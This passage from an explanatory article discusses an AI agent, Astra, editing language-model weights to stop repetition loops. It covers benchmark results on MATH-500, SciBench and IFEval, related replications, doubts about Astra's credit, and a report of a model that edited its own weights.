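All three searches edited layer 23, whereas the MIT edit was at layers 15 and 19. This casts some doubt on whether Astra had found a single source of the loops. Repetition probably involves many layers, and an edit at any of several places may interrupt it.

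Layer 23 also appears to be the model's last layer, counting from zero. If so, the Shanghai edits support elicitation more strongly than the MIT edit does, for the same reason that the last-layer vectors Sinii and colleagues trained by reward support it.

Hu and colleagues then tested the main mathematics edit on other tasks. It raised the score on SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, from 1.38% to 21.48%. An edit that Astra had designed for SciBench reached only 18.49%. We would expect this if the same obstacle lowered scores on both tests and the mathematics edit happened to remove more of it.

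The IFEval results are less clear. The mathematics edit raised IFEval from 21.4% to 33.58%, while an edit designed for IFEval reached 58.12%. The IFEval edit raised MATH-500 from 8.35% to 21.4%, well short of 37.8%. A common obstacle can explain why each edit helped with the other task, but something specific to each task may account for the rest of the gains. Or the one-column edit may have left more loops in place than the MIT edit, which raised IFEval to 62.3%.

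No edit raised the small model's score on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, above zero. Astra also failed to improve Qwen3.5-9B at mathematics. That model already solved 97.7% of MATH-500, and the best candidate edit gained 29.69 points on practice problems but lost 0.35 on the test. Astra kept the original weights in six of the 16 searches that Hu and colleagues ran across seven benchmarks, including this one.

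*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a 2026 replication, covers parts of the MIT work other than the repair. In it, language models write programs into weights and read a network's input layers. Anyone who wants to check the original repair can start with the experiment logs. Takehi and colleagues put these on GitHub with the prompts, code and edited networks, according to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*.

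### How much credit Astra deserves

Some of the scepticism is about Astra rather than the repair itself. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* describes the loop as a known bug. It also reports that Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who wasn't involved, thinks Astra could probably fix it only because its training covered earlier experiments by people.

*Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment called ThinkEdit, in which researchers edited the output weights of attention heads along a direction that separates short from long reasoning. They wanted to stop a model from reasoning too briefly, roughly the opposite of Qwen's problem. The same paper proposes a way of editing weights that also needs only forward runs of the model.

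Looping may also have a simpler remedy. Many programs for running language models have a repetition penalty, a setting that makes recently used tokens less likely. Keeping the settings fixed was the right way to measure the edit, but it leaves open how much of the gain a different setting would have produced. Similarly, when reflection was suppressed in a small reasoning model, much of the benefit probably came from the model finishing within the limit.

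It's also unclear how many other models can do what Astra did. Marasini and colleagues found that the agents they tested could write working control programs for small networks but couldn't yet patch language models. They tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, among others, but not Astra.

Gains look smaller when the model being edited works better to begin with. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes work by Fan, Liu and colleagues in which a 27-billion-weight model edited itself. Its best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 mathematics problems it hadn't practised on, with eight answers per problem. In eight sessions under the same rules, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them.
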